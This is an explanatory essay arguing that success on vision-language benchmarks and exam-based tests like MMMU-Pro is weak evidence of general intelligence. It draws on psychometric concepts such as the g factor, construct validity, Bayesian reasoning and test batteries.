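# Why success on vision-language tasks and exams may be weak evidence of general intelligence

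## Vision-language benchmarks and the idea of general intelligence

A vision-language benchmark is a fixed set of questions about images, with known answers, that researchers use to grade and compare AI systems. These systems are multimodal language models, which take images and text, and sometimes sound or video, and answer in text. Many of the best-known benchmarks use questions from school and university exams, and people often read a high score on them as a sign of intelligence. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) object to that reading in *M3GIA*, a benchmark they modelled on human intelligence tests. They argue that success on separate tasks does not by itself show how intelligent a system is. They take the point from psychology, where "general intelligence" has a narrower and more technical meaning than in ordinary speech.

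### How a language model takes in an image

A language model splits text into words or parts of words and looks up a vector for each piece, which is a long list of numbers learned in training. It uses these vectors to compute the next piece of text. Before such a model can accept a picture, engineers have to turn the picture into vectors of the same kind.

The usual way to give a language model an image starts with cutting the image into a grid of small patches. An image encoder, a separate neural network trained on many pictures, turns the patches into vectors that carry information about shapes, objects and lettering. A small connecting network then converts those vectors into the format of word vectors, and the language model receives them in one sequence with the words of the question. Designs differ mostly in the connector. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) describes several early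 ones. LLaVA-1.5 projects the encoder's output into the word space of the language model Vicuna. BLIP-2 places a small set of trainable "queries" between an image encoder and a language model, both of which stay unchanged. Fuyu projects the patches directly into the text space. In each case a language model writes the answer. That model has usually already been trained at length on text, and it can use what it learned there to answer questions about pictures.

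### Single tasks and exams

A task-level benchmark is a fixed set of questions, of one or more kinds, scored by the share answered correctly. The older image benchmarks each cover a single task. In recognition, the model names an object or one of its attributes, and in captioning, it describes a picture in a sentence. Other benchmarks require it to read the lettering on a sign or shop front. In visual question answering, it answers a short question about a photograph, such as what colour the bus in a street scene is.

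Models became good at these tasks early. Yue and colleagues report that by 2023 an open model named CogVLM had reached 85% on VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about photographs, and 93% on RefCOCO, where the model must find the object a phrase describes. In response, researchers built broader benchmarks such as MMBench, which covers 20 abilities, from locating objects to social reasoning, though most of its questions still require perception and common sense more than expert knowledge.

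Exams offered a harder standard. The rationale for MMMU, the most widely used exam benchmark for images, was that college exams are a natural place to start testing whether a system performs like a skilled adult, because colleges designed them to evaluate skilled adults. About 50 students collected its 11,550 questions from textbooks, quizzes and online course material in 30 subjects, from art history to electronics. The images include photographs, charts, maps, sheet music, chemical structures and medical scans. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, likens MMMU to a qualifying exam in a professional field. One question in MMMU-Pro, the successor to MMMU, shows a picture of a historical trend and asks whether the best explanation is migration into Central Asia, the spread of pathogens across the Silk Road, invasions by Mongol tribes, or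 famine after crop failures.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) revises the MMMU benchmark because text-only models could answer some of the original questions without the picture. It removes many of those questions, raises the number of answer options from four to as many as ten, and adds a second version of every remaining question in which the text appears inside a photo or screenshot. It has 1,730 questions, each in both formats.

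Three other exam-style benchmarks come up often in the debate, and they test vision to very different degrees. M3Exam has about 12,300 multiple-choice questions in nine languages, which *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) traces to primary, middle and high school exams. Only about 23% of them require an image, according to *Kaleidoscope* (2025). AGIEval has 8,062 questions from sources such as the American SAT, the Chinese college entrance exam, law school admission tests and lawyer qualification tests. Writers on multimodal models cite it regularly, but it is text only (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, *AGIEval*, 2023), so scores on it don't measure vision. MathVista combines mathematical questions from 28 older image datasets with three new ones. One of the new sets, IQTest, has 228 items drawn from puzzle figures on online learning platforms (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, *MathVista*, 2023).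 MathVista is therefore partly an exam, partly a collection of single tasks and, to a small extent, an intelligence test.

### What a score means

The score is nearly always accuracy, the percentage of questions with a correct final answer. For multiple choice, a program reads off the letter the model chose. Open answers are harder to score. In MathVista, where 45% of the questions are open, the model writes a full response, a second language model extracts the short answer, and a program converts it into a standard form and compares it with the key. AGIEval avoids this difficulty by excluding every question that would need a human marker. None of these schemes gives marks for working, so a lucky guess scores the same as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning.

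The baseline for multiple-choice benchmarks is the score from blind guessing, which averages 25% on questions with four options. On MMMU it is between 22% and 24%, because about 6% of the questions are open-ended and a guesser gets almost none of those right. MMMU-Pro has more options per question, which lowers the baseline to about 12.8% in the standard format and 12.4% in the screenshot format.

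Guessing can raise a multiple-choice score well above the share of answers a test-taker knows. If a test-taker knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance *c* of being right each time, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*) × *c*. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 55.7% on MMMU when the benchmark appeared. With *c* at 24%, that corresponds to knowing about 42% of the answers. By the same formula, a score of 50% on a four-option test corresponds to knowing about a third of the answers. These estimates are rough because real test-takers also rule out some options and guess among the others.

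Scores also need a human baseline, and the baselines vary in quality. MMMU's human experts were 90 final-year college students, three for each subject, who each answered 30 questions in their own field with their textbooks at hand. The weakest group scored 76.2%, the middle group 82.6% and the best 88.6%. For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues did not test people again. They estimated a human range of 73.0% to 85.4% from the original MMMU answers, assuming that people do as well with a screenshot as with separate text and image. MathVista's human score, 60.3%, comes from online workers with at least a high school diploma, who had 20 minutes for five questions. Beating the human baseline on MathVista therefore means outscoring a very different group from the one tested for MMMU.

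### Scores in late 2026

Models have since closed the gap to the experts. In late November 2026, *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, a regularly updated results page from the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first with 89%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 89% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88%. Vals AI, a second evaluator, has stopped running the test on new models because the scores have bunched near the top. The final ranking in its *MMMU Pro* (2026), dated September 1, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.64%. The top twelve models, from five developers including Anthropic, are within three points of each other. Each score has a standard deviation of about one point, so the order within this group means little. Vals AI tested every model in the four-option format, which is easier than the ten-option and screenshot versions averaged in the official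 score. Under the same conditions, a GPT-4o model from August 2024 scored 64%.

The laboratories have changed which tests they report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, omits MMMU-Pro from its results table. Like MMMU-Pro, several of the tests it includes barely separate the models. All six models in the table score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions in text. Google DeepMind lists two other tests under multimodal understanding for Gemini 4, and scores on these still vary widely. They range from 72.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon down to 46.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Chartography, and from 58.6% to 41.9% on Blueprint-Bench 2, which uses a similarity score.

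Many vision-language benchmark questions are now too easy to be useful for comparing models. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models of different strengths on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, and average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the questions. After removing such saturated questions, faulty ones and those that models could answer without the image, *MMGist* kept only 15.7% of the questions in MMMU, compared with 96% in ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles. The models tested predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the share of easy questions has probably grown since.

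A saturated test can no longer rank the best models. It may still be good evidence that they all have the ability in question, but only if it measures that ability, which is disputed.

### General intelligence in psychology

Psychologists call the unobserved property that a test is meant to measure a construct. Reasoning is one, and so is general intelligence. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the case for it has to come from patterns in the scores. (Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.)

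In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common on the surface. Scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Researchers have found it in many populations and with many sets of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the literature as showing that a single statistical dimension, called the general factor of intelligence or *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

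Spearman's explanation fits in one line:

score = loading × *g* + remainder

Here both the score and *g* are measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The factor loading is how strongly the test is linked to *g*, from 0 for no link to 1 for a complete one. The remainder covers whatever is specific to that test, including luck on the day. If a test has a loading of 0.8, a person one standard deviation above average in *g* should score 0.8 standard deviations above average on it, give or take the remainder.

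If the remainders of different tests are unrelated, the tests can correlate only through *g*, and the correlation between any two equals the product of their loadings. For example, three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 have correlations of 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. Psychologists can observe only the correlations, so they calculate the loadings from them. The first test's loading is the square root of 0.56 × 0.40 ÷ 0.35, which is 0.8. With four or more tests, there may be no set of loadings that fits all the correlations, in which case the one-factor model fails.

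The correlations that *g* summarises are well established, but a good fit does not show what causes them. Krakauer separates a statistical *g*, which summarises the correlations, from a causal *g*, a real capacity that produces them. Spearman believed in the causal *g* and spoke of "mental energy". Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if the tests drew on large, overlapping samples of small, independent mental processes. In a later theory, the correlations arise because abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. However, *g* does predict school and job performance, and different sets of tests yield versions of *g* that correlate above 0.95.

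One factor also leaves a lot out, since some tests correlate with each other more strongly than *g* alone would predict. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, or CHC model, deals with this by arranging human abilities in three layers. At the bottom are more than 80 narrow abilities, such as knowledge of word meanings. Above them stand 16 broad ones, nine of which have strong support, and *g* is at the top. Three of the broad abilities matter most for vision-language models, and Song and colleagues give definitions and test questions for each:

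- **Fluid reasoning** (Gf) is the ability to solve problems with unfamiliar material. Typical questions ask for the next number in a series or the missing piece of an abstract pattern.
- **Acquired knowledge** (Gc), also known as crystallised intelligence, is the breadth and depth of what a person has learned from a culture, and the ability to apply it. Vocabulary questions are a standard measure.
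- **Visual processing** (Gv) is the ability to perceive visual patterns and transform them in the mind, for example to pick out a block after someone has rotated it.

MMMU is designed to measure perception, knowledge and reasoning together, and a single question can require all three. MMMU attributes 35% of the 150 GPT-4V errors it analyzes to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning, but a model's overall score is a single percentage that does not separate these causes.

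### Competence across many tasks

In everyday use, and in most talk of artificial general intelligence, "general" instead means able to do many different things well. The definition behind MMMU is of this kind. It comes from a scale of AI progress by Morris and colleagues, on which an "expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a broad range of tasks. Yue and colleagues consider a strong score on their exam, MMMU, necessary for a system at that level but not sufficient, because no one has established which score matches the 90th percentile and because exams are only some of the tasks such a system would face.

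Competence in this sense belongs to one system and can be checked one task at a time. Spearman's *g* describes differences within a group of test-takers, so a single test-taker, however able, cannot show a positive manifold. Broad competence and a general factor can each occur without the other. If ten models all scored exactly 90% on every exam, each would be broadly competent, but their scores would not vary, so no correlation could be computed and no general factor found. Ten weak models could show a very strong general factor if those that did slightly better on one test also did slightly better on all the rest.

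## The argument, premise by premise

Song and colleagues argue in *M3GIA* that success on separate tasks does not show how intelligent a system is. They apply this objection to exams as well as single-task benchmarks, though more cautiously. They accept that exam benchmarks such as AGIEval have improved the testing of skills that matter to people, but they doubt that exam questions are suited to assessing intelligence because, according to psychological research, surface performance on tasks is not a "solid indicator" of intelligence even in people.

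Song and colleagues also object to broader benchmarks such as MMBench because no theory justifies the choice of abilities they test. As a result, the categories still describe tasks more than the mental abilities behind them. Song and colleagues propose a test based on the CHC model instead.

### The source of the claim about people

Song and colleagues cite only one work for both claims about intelligence, Poldrack and Yarkoni's *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (2016), a review of how scientists can use brain imaging to work out which brain systems support which mental functions. In the passage closest to the argument, Poldrack and Yarkoni warn about how tasks are named. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind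 briefly and use it. Researchers who use the phrase are claiming, often without noticing, that the task isolates this one mental function. A plainer name, such as "delayed response task", would avoid that theoretical claim.

In 99 of the abstracts, the phrase was "N-back working memory task". In an N-back task, people watch a series of items and report whether each one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. Other psychologists have seriously questioned whether it measures working memory. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl had already cautioned psychologists more generally against confusing a construct with the procedure for measuring it.

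The warning applies easily to AI. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), from the University of Oxford, notes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself, describing a good score on a mathematics benchmark as "general mathematical reasoning". However, Poldrack and Yarkoni do not show that human test scores are poor indicators of intelligence. Doubts about the N-back task concern one task and one mental function, whereas the general factor from a varied set of tests predicts school and job performance. Song and colleagues also rely on task performance, since *M3GIA* consists of multiple-choice questions. Their argument therefore requires the narrower claim that task performance is a good guide to an ability only when further evidence connects the two.

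### Four premises

With the narrower claim in place, the argument has four premises:

1. A benchmark score records performance on a sample of questions.
2. Different processes can produce the same performance.
3. In people, validation evidence justifies the step from a score to an ability.
4. For models, that evidence is missing or adverse.

The conclusion is that a high score alone is weak evidence that a model has general intelligence. In this form, the argument assumes that human scores are often good indicators of general intelligence, but for reasons that psychologists had to establish by research on people. It no longer depends on human scores being poor indicators.

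### What a score records

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a benchmark score supports only the prediction that the model will do about as well on new questions of the same kind, unless we make further assumptions about the ability behind the score. Even that prediction is justified only if the test questions are independent of the model, which rules out training on them, and are a large enough random sample of that kind of question.

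MMMU-Pro easily has enough questions. With 1,730, the luck of which ones went into the test typically shifts a score of 90% by less than one percentage point. The other conditions are harder to meet, because the original MMMU questions are not a random sample from any defined set of exam questions, and developers may have trained models on some of them.

Scores can fall even when a new test closely copies the old one. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a benchmark in which models classify photographs. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new photographs using the original procedure, and models did about 11% to 14% worse on them. The ranking of the models stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore fairly good evidence of which model classifies images better, but poorer evidence of how well any of them will do on other images. Inferring general intelligence from exam results means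 generalizing much further, and Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that each step away from the original questions needs its own support.

More questions from the same source do not supply that support. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of a model that does well on a legal benchmark. Its success fits the descriptions "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions about a supplied text" and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". All three lead to the same predictions for the test questions, but to different predictions for a request for a research memo that cites current law. Reynolds takes the point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule that emeralds are green, but also the rule that they are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, so the observations alone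 do not favour either rule.

### Different ways to the same answer

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the difference with a traveller named Maha. She can find her way well or badly whether or not she has a map. Because simple rules of thumb work in many places, good navigation does not show that she has one.

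Poldrack and Yarkoni describe a similar case from psychology, in which slower responses don't necessarily mean more work for memory, even if that explanation seems natural. People respond more slowly when a memory task gives them more to remember, but they also do so when the pictures on a screen are smaller, and few psychologists would say that small pictures burden working memory.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning behind AI models' answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three models for both the rule and the finished grid, then compared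 the models' rules with ones that people had written in an earlier study.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a person wrote that as the rule. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a rule that finds the least frequent values, sorts them and returns the second smallest. Its rule happens to fit all the examples and gives the correct grid, but it doesn't use the idea of a middle.

OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles when they were given as text, with a number for each colour, while people working from images solved 73%. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's, although Beger and colleagues could not classify roughly 19% of the human rules. A model's written rule may also not reflect how it reached its answer, but the rules matched the grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers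 checked.

Some of the results favor the models. When the puzzles were given as text, nearly three quarters of o3's correct answers came with the intended rule, so a correct answer was a fair sign that the model had grasped the idea. When the puzzles were given as images, accuracy understated how often the models found the rule. With programming tools, o3 produced a correct grid for 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 6% and 24%. All three models date from 2025, and the proportions may differ for current ones.

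### The evidence behind human tests

People also guess, memorise and use tricks, so their performance can differ from their ability just as a machine's can. But human tests are backed by research on the people who take them. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) describes how psychologists build a test. They define the construct, write questions that should reflect it, and give the questions to a sample of the intended population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They then check whether the answers vary together as the theory predicts, change the questions and repeat the process. They use the scores to describe individuals or predict behaviour only after completing these steps.

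This work justifies a particular use of a test on a particular population. The SAT, for example, is meant for older adolescents, and a young child's score would not mean the same thing. The evidence also varies from test to test, as the doubts about the N-back task show. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers human reasoning tests open to dispute but thinks the evidence supports treating them as meaningful measures of what people ordinarily mean by "reasoning".

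### The missing evidence for models

Sühr and colleagues argue that a human test loses this backing when a language model takes it, because the model does not come from the population on which psychologists calibrated the test and the construct itself may not apply to it. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

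Most AI benchmarks have never had comparable backing. According to Reynolds, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) documented weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language-model benchmarks. Claims about what a benchmark measures can also become broader after its release. Sühr and colleagues report that the paper introducing MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam benchmark, described three earlier benchmarks as measures of general intelligence, although their creators had never said so.

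*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that models often fail slightly altered versions of tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Two versions of a test that measure the same ability should give similar results. The survey adds that researchers seldom check whether scores on such tests predict how models behave with real users.

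This premise could become false as research continues. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* estimates models' underlying abilities from their scores on many benchmarks. These estimates predict results on unfamiliar kinds of benchmark better than estimates based on a model's size and training do. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with Sühr and colleagues that researchers should not simply give human tests to models, but they think properly validated ability tests for models would be useful. They see the obstacle as theoretical, since it remains unclear how a language model's "cognition" works and whether it is comparable to a person's.

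### Weak evidence, no evidence and evidence against

A high score is weak evidence of general intelligence if it only slightly raises the probability that the model is generally intelligent. If the score leaves that probability unchanged, it is no evidence, and if it lowers the probability, it is evidence against general intelligence. The four premises support only the conclusion that the evidence is weak.

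A high score would be no evidence of general intelligence only if systems without it scored high just as often as systems with it. The premises imply only that other processes can produce high scores, and leave open how often they do. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) objects that inferring an ability from success on a benchmark commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent: if a system has common sense, it will pass the test; it passes the test; therefore it has common sense. The objection is correct that passing doesn't prove the ability, but passing can still be evidence of it. Rain requires clouds, and clouds don't prove that it will rain, but in an example from Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), seeing clouds raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.67.

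*Line Goes Up?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that benchmark performance is highly unsuitable as a measure of general competence. That may be right as advice about measurement, but a score too unreliable to serve as a measure can still provide some evidence. How much it provides also depends on the claim. As Reynolds points out, the same result can strongly support a prediction about similar questions but barely support one about open-ended professional work.

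Concluding that a model has no intelligence would require separate evidence, usually from failures, and failures also have more than one explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot give its answer in the format a theory-of-mind test requires, yet may show theory of mind in the probabilities it assigns to different answers. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure shows that a model lacks an ability only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. On the image puzzles in ConceptARC, for example, the models often stated the right rule and then drew the wrong grid.

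### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how weak the evidence can be. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 AI systems have a certain ability, so the probability that a given system has it is 0.2 before any test. Suppose also that 90% of those 200 systems, or 180, score high on a benchmark.

The probability that a high-scoring system has the ability now depends on how many of the 800 systems without it also score high. If 10% do, there are 80 of them alongside the 180 high-scoring systems that have the ability, and the probability is 180 ÷ 260, or 0.69. If 60% do, perhaps because the benchmark allows shortcuts, there are 480 of them, and the probability is only 180 ÷ 660, or 0.27.

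| Systems without the ability that score high | Probability of the ability after a high score | Probability after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the score provides no evidence either way. In the middle row, a low score is more informative than a high one, because most systems pass whether or not they have the ability. But if many able systems fail for unrelated reasons, such as trouble reading the image, a low score is also weak evidence.

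Written as a formula, the calculation is:

P(ability | high score) = P(high score | ability) × P(ability) ÷ P(high score)

Poldrack and Yarkoni use the same formula for what they call reverse inference, which means inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain region. Here the activity corresponds to the high score and the mental process to the ability. If a region is active during almost every mental process, its activity is weak evidence for any one of them. In an earlier paper, Poldrack states that the same limit applies to behavioural data, which include test scores.

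That paper also estimates the numbers from a database of brain imaging studies. An area associated with language was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (about 19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (about 8%). If the probability of language processing starts at 0.5, activity in the area raises it to 0.69. The ratio of the two percentages, about 2.3, is the Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence separately from the starting probability. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and anything higher is strong. In the benchmark example, the factor is 9 when 10% of the systems without the ability score high and 1.5 when 60% do.

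The rate of misleading high scores is very hard to estimate for general intelligence. Poldrack could count the comparisons that did not involve language because the database labelled them. A similar count for a benchmark would need models that lack general intelligence, and researchers have no agreed way to identify them independently of the benchmark. The 10% and 60% figures are therefore illustrations, and much of the disagreement about high scores is in effect about which figure is closer to the truth.

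Success on several benchmarks can be much stronger evidence than success on one. Suppose that ten benchmarks each have a Bayes factor of 1.5, and that their results are independent both among systems with the ability and among systems without it. High scores on all ten would then raise the probability that a system has the ability from 0.2 to 0.94. But if one shortcut works on all ten, so that any system that passes one passes the rest, the probability rises only to 0.27, the same as after passing one.

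## What entitles a tester to infer an ability from a score

Psychologists cannot check a test score against a person's true intelligence. They have worked on this problem since the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate about a test before publishing it. The idea of construct validity came from that work, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set it out.

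Some tests are easy to validate because they have a criterion, an outcome that the researcher wants to predict. For a test that selects trainee pilots, the criterion is flying skill, so a researcher gives the test to applicants, records how well each one later flies, and computes the correlation. Reasoning and intelligence have no criterion that everyone accepts. School grades depend partly on intelligence but also on effort and teaching, so a test may correlate weakly with grades because grades are a poor measure of intelligence. Psychologists disagree about what to use in place of a criterion.

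### Three accounts of construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. In the network for reasoning, people who reason well should be good at continuing number series and solving syllogisms, and should tend to have good working memory. If scores on a new test fit these expectations, the tester has grounds for reading them as measures of reasoning. If they don't fit, something is wrong with the test or the theory.

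Freiesleben adapts this account to AI in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Researchers would first write down which tasks make up the ability and how it relates to other abilities, with the CHC model as a starting point. They would then build a benchmark for each narrow task and check that the questions represent the task, that independently built benchmarks for the same task agree, and that the scores predict the outcomes people care about. They would combine the task scores into a score for reasoning only after these checks, and then test, across many models, whether it correlates with other abilities as the theory predicts.

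The predictions may fail. For example, some research suggests that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, although the two are correlated in people. Perhaps the reasoning benchmark measures something else, or reasoning in models depends less on working memory. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate their tests carefully.

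Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane shifted attention from the test to the conclusions people draw from it. On their account, a tester has to state the intended interpretation of a score, set out the assumptions that connect the score to that interpretation, and support each assumption. An interpretation needs more support the further it goes beyond the test.

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) consider a system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, because the two kinds of problem often call for similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence of expert human reasoning in mathematics, which also takes common sense and adaptability. A system could lack that broader ability and still answer the textbook questions.

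Messick also counted the consequences of using a score as part of validity, and for AI these can be serious. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and the classification brings extra legal duties. Freiesleben objects that including so much makes validity hard to define, and that an account focused on conclusions does little to explain what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a network behind them.

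Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, offer a simpler and stricter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because heat makes mercury expand. By this definition, even a large correlation is not enough. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children because both increase with age, but it does not measure vocabulary.

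To meet the causal standard, a benchmark for reasoning would need evidence that models have an internal capacity for reasoning and that this capacity produces their correct answers. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers. Freiesleben thinks this falls well short of supporting a claim about reasoning. The standard is also hard to meet for people, because psychologists still dispute whether a causal *g* exists. Freiesleben therefore prefers the network account, and answers Borsboom that if a real ability does cause the scores, the predicted correlations should appear, so finding them is a necessary check even if it is not sufficient.

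The accounts are compatible, and some psychologists combine them. A network gives the construct its meaning, an argument justifies a particular use of the score, and a causal explanation, if available, strengthens both. All three require evidence from outside the test, so none would justify inferring general intelligence from an exam score alone.

### Convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence

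Suppose researchers build a benchmark for visual reasoning and run it on fifty models. Each question shows a flat cardboard pattern and four boxes, and the model has to choose the box that the pattern would fold into.

Convergent evidence comes from agreement with other measures of the same ability. Models that do well at folding should also do well on, say, a test that shows a photograph of a room and asks how the furniture would look from the opposite door. Agreement is stronger evidence if the second test has different authors and a different format, such as written answers. Two multiple-choice tests might agree only because some models are better at ruling out options.

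A benchmark also needs discriminant evidence, which shows that its scores differ from measures of other abilities. Scores on the folding test should correlate less strongly with scores on a vocabulary quiz than with scores on the room test. If both correlations are equally strong, the researchers have no good reason to call the ability "visual reasoning" rather than something broader. The correlation with the vocabulary quiz need not be zero, since even in people, different mental abilities correlate with one another.

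Predictive evidence links the scores to a later outcome outside the test. The researchers could have the same models guide people through assembling furniture from a diagram and count how often each model picks the right part. If the folding scores predict these counts, the scores are useful for choosing a model for that job, even if the researchers are still unsure what ability they reflect.

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a design that separates the effect of an ability from the effect of the test format. Researchers measure every ability with every format and compare the correlations. If multiple-choice folding questions correlate 0.7 with written-answer folding questions and 0.3 with multiple-choice vocabulary questions, the shared ability matters more than the shared format. If the correlations were reversed, the scores would depend more on the format than on the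 ability they are supposed to measure.

### Why a battery is better evidence than one test

Psychologists rarely estimate *g* from a single kind of question. They use a battery, which is a set of different tests, and Spearman's equation shows why. If a test has a loading of 0.6 on *g*, its scores correlate 0.60 with *g*, so *g* accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of the variation in scores. The remainder in the equation accounts for the other 64%.

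Now add up a person's scores on ten such tests, assuming that the remainders are unrelated. The contributions of *g* all point in the same direction, so together they amount to 10 × 0.6 = 6 standard deviations of a single test, which is a variance of 36. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) The remainders partly cancel out, and their variances add up to only 10 × 0.64 = 6.4. The total score has a variance of 42.4 and a standard deviation of about 6.51, so its correlation with *g* is 6 ÷ 6.51, or 0.92. For any number of tests *n*, the formula is:

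correlation with *g* = 0.6*n* ÷ √(0.36*n*² + 0.64*n*)

The total score on ten of these tests gives a much better estimate of an individual's *g* than a score on one. If someone scores two standard deviations above average on one test, the best estimate of their *g* is 1.2 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of 0.8. If they score that high on the total of ten, the estimate rises to 1.84 and the typical error falls to 0.39.

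The calculation depends on the tests having different weaknesses. Suppose all ten use the same format, and skill with this format is unrelated to *g* but has a loading of 0.4 on every test. Format skill then adds up across the tests just as *g* does.

| Number of tests | Correlation of the total with *g*, unrelated remainders | Correlation with *g*, shared format skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
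| 2 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

If the tests share a format skill, the correlation cannot exceed 0.83, however many tests the battery contains. The same limit applies to adding more questions of one kind. MMMU-Pro covers 30 subjects, which helps, but its questions are all multiple-choice exam questions with images, so they could all draw on much besides general ability.

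### What batteries measure in people

If a battery mostly measures *g*, two batteries with different tests should rank people in nearly the same order. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave three batteries to one group and found that the three *g* factors were completely correlated. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with five batteries and a very different group, 500 Dutch seamen of similar age and with a somewhat narrow range of ability. The seamen took many tests of perception and dexterity and few that relied on language. Even so, nearly all the correlations between the *g* factors were at least 0.95.

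The exceptions all involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, and the lowest correlation was 0.77. This test consists of four very similar tasks, in which people choose the missing part of an abstract pattern. These four versions of one task gave a noticeably different *g* from the broader batteries, even though psychologists often treat such puzzles as an especially pure measure of reasoning. The variety of tasks in a test seems to matter more than the quality of any one type of question.

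These figures are correlations between statistically estimated factors, with the remainders taken out. Two total scores would agree less closely. The agreement also doesn't show what *g* is, because Thomson's theory predicts it too: two broad batteries would each draw on a large sample of the same small mental processes. The question therefore stays open on Borsboom's definition, but the agreement is strong convergent evidence on the other two accounts.

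The predictive evidence is also good, and *g* is especially closely linked to schooling. When psychologists extract one general factor from a battery of cognitive tests and another from a battery of school achievement tests, the two correlate at about 0.83 on average, and more strongly in older pupils. So in people, a broad set of exam results is a fairly good indicator of general intelligence. This is probably one reason a model's exam scores seem so impressive.

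Song and colleagues' remark that surface performance is not a solid indicator of intelligence is therefore right about single tests, since a loading of 0.6 leaves most of the variation unexplained. But it is largely wrong about broad batteries, which also record only performance. Batteries are good indicators in people because the tests differ, *g* contributes to performance on all of them, and decades of research have confirmed both points. For models, researchers would first have to show that the tests relate to ability in the same way as in people.

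### Gains from practice and coaching

A score can also rise without a matching rise in the ability. People usually do better the second time they take an intelligence test, and coaching helps too. If practice made them more intelligent in general, their scores should improve most on the tests that load most heavily on *g*.

Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues examined this prediction in 2007. They combined 64 studies in which almost 27,000 people in total had taken the same battery twice. For each battery, they correlated the tests' loadings on *g* with the average gain on each test, a technique called the method of correlated vectors. After they corrected for statistical errors, the combined correlation was −1.00, so the gains were largest on the tests that depended least on *g*. In a separate study of South Africans trained on Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, they compared individual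 puzzles and found a correlation of −0.39. They concluded that the gains were not gains in *g*.

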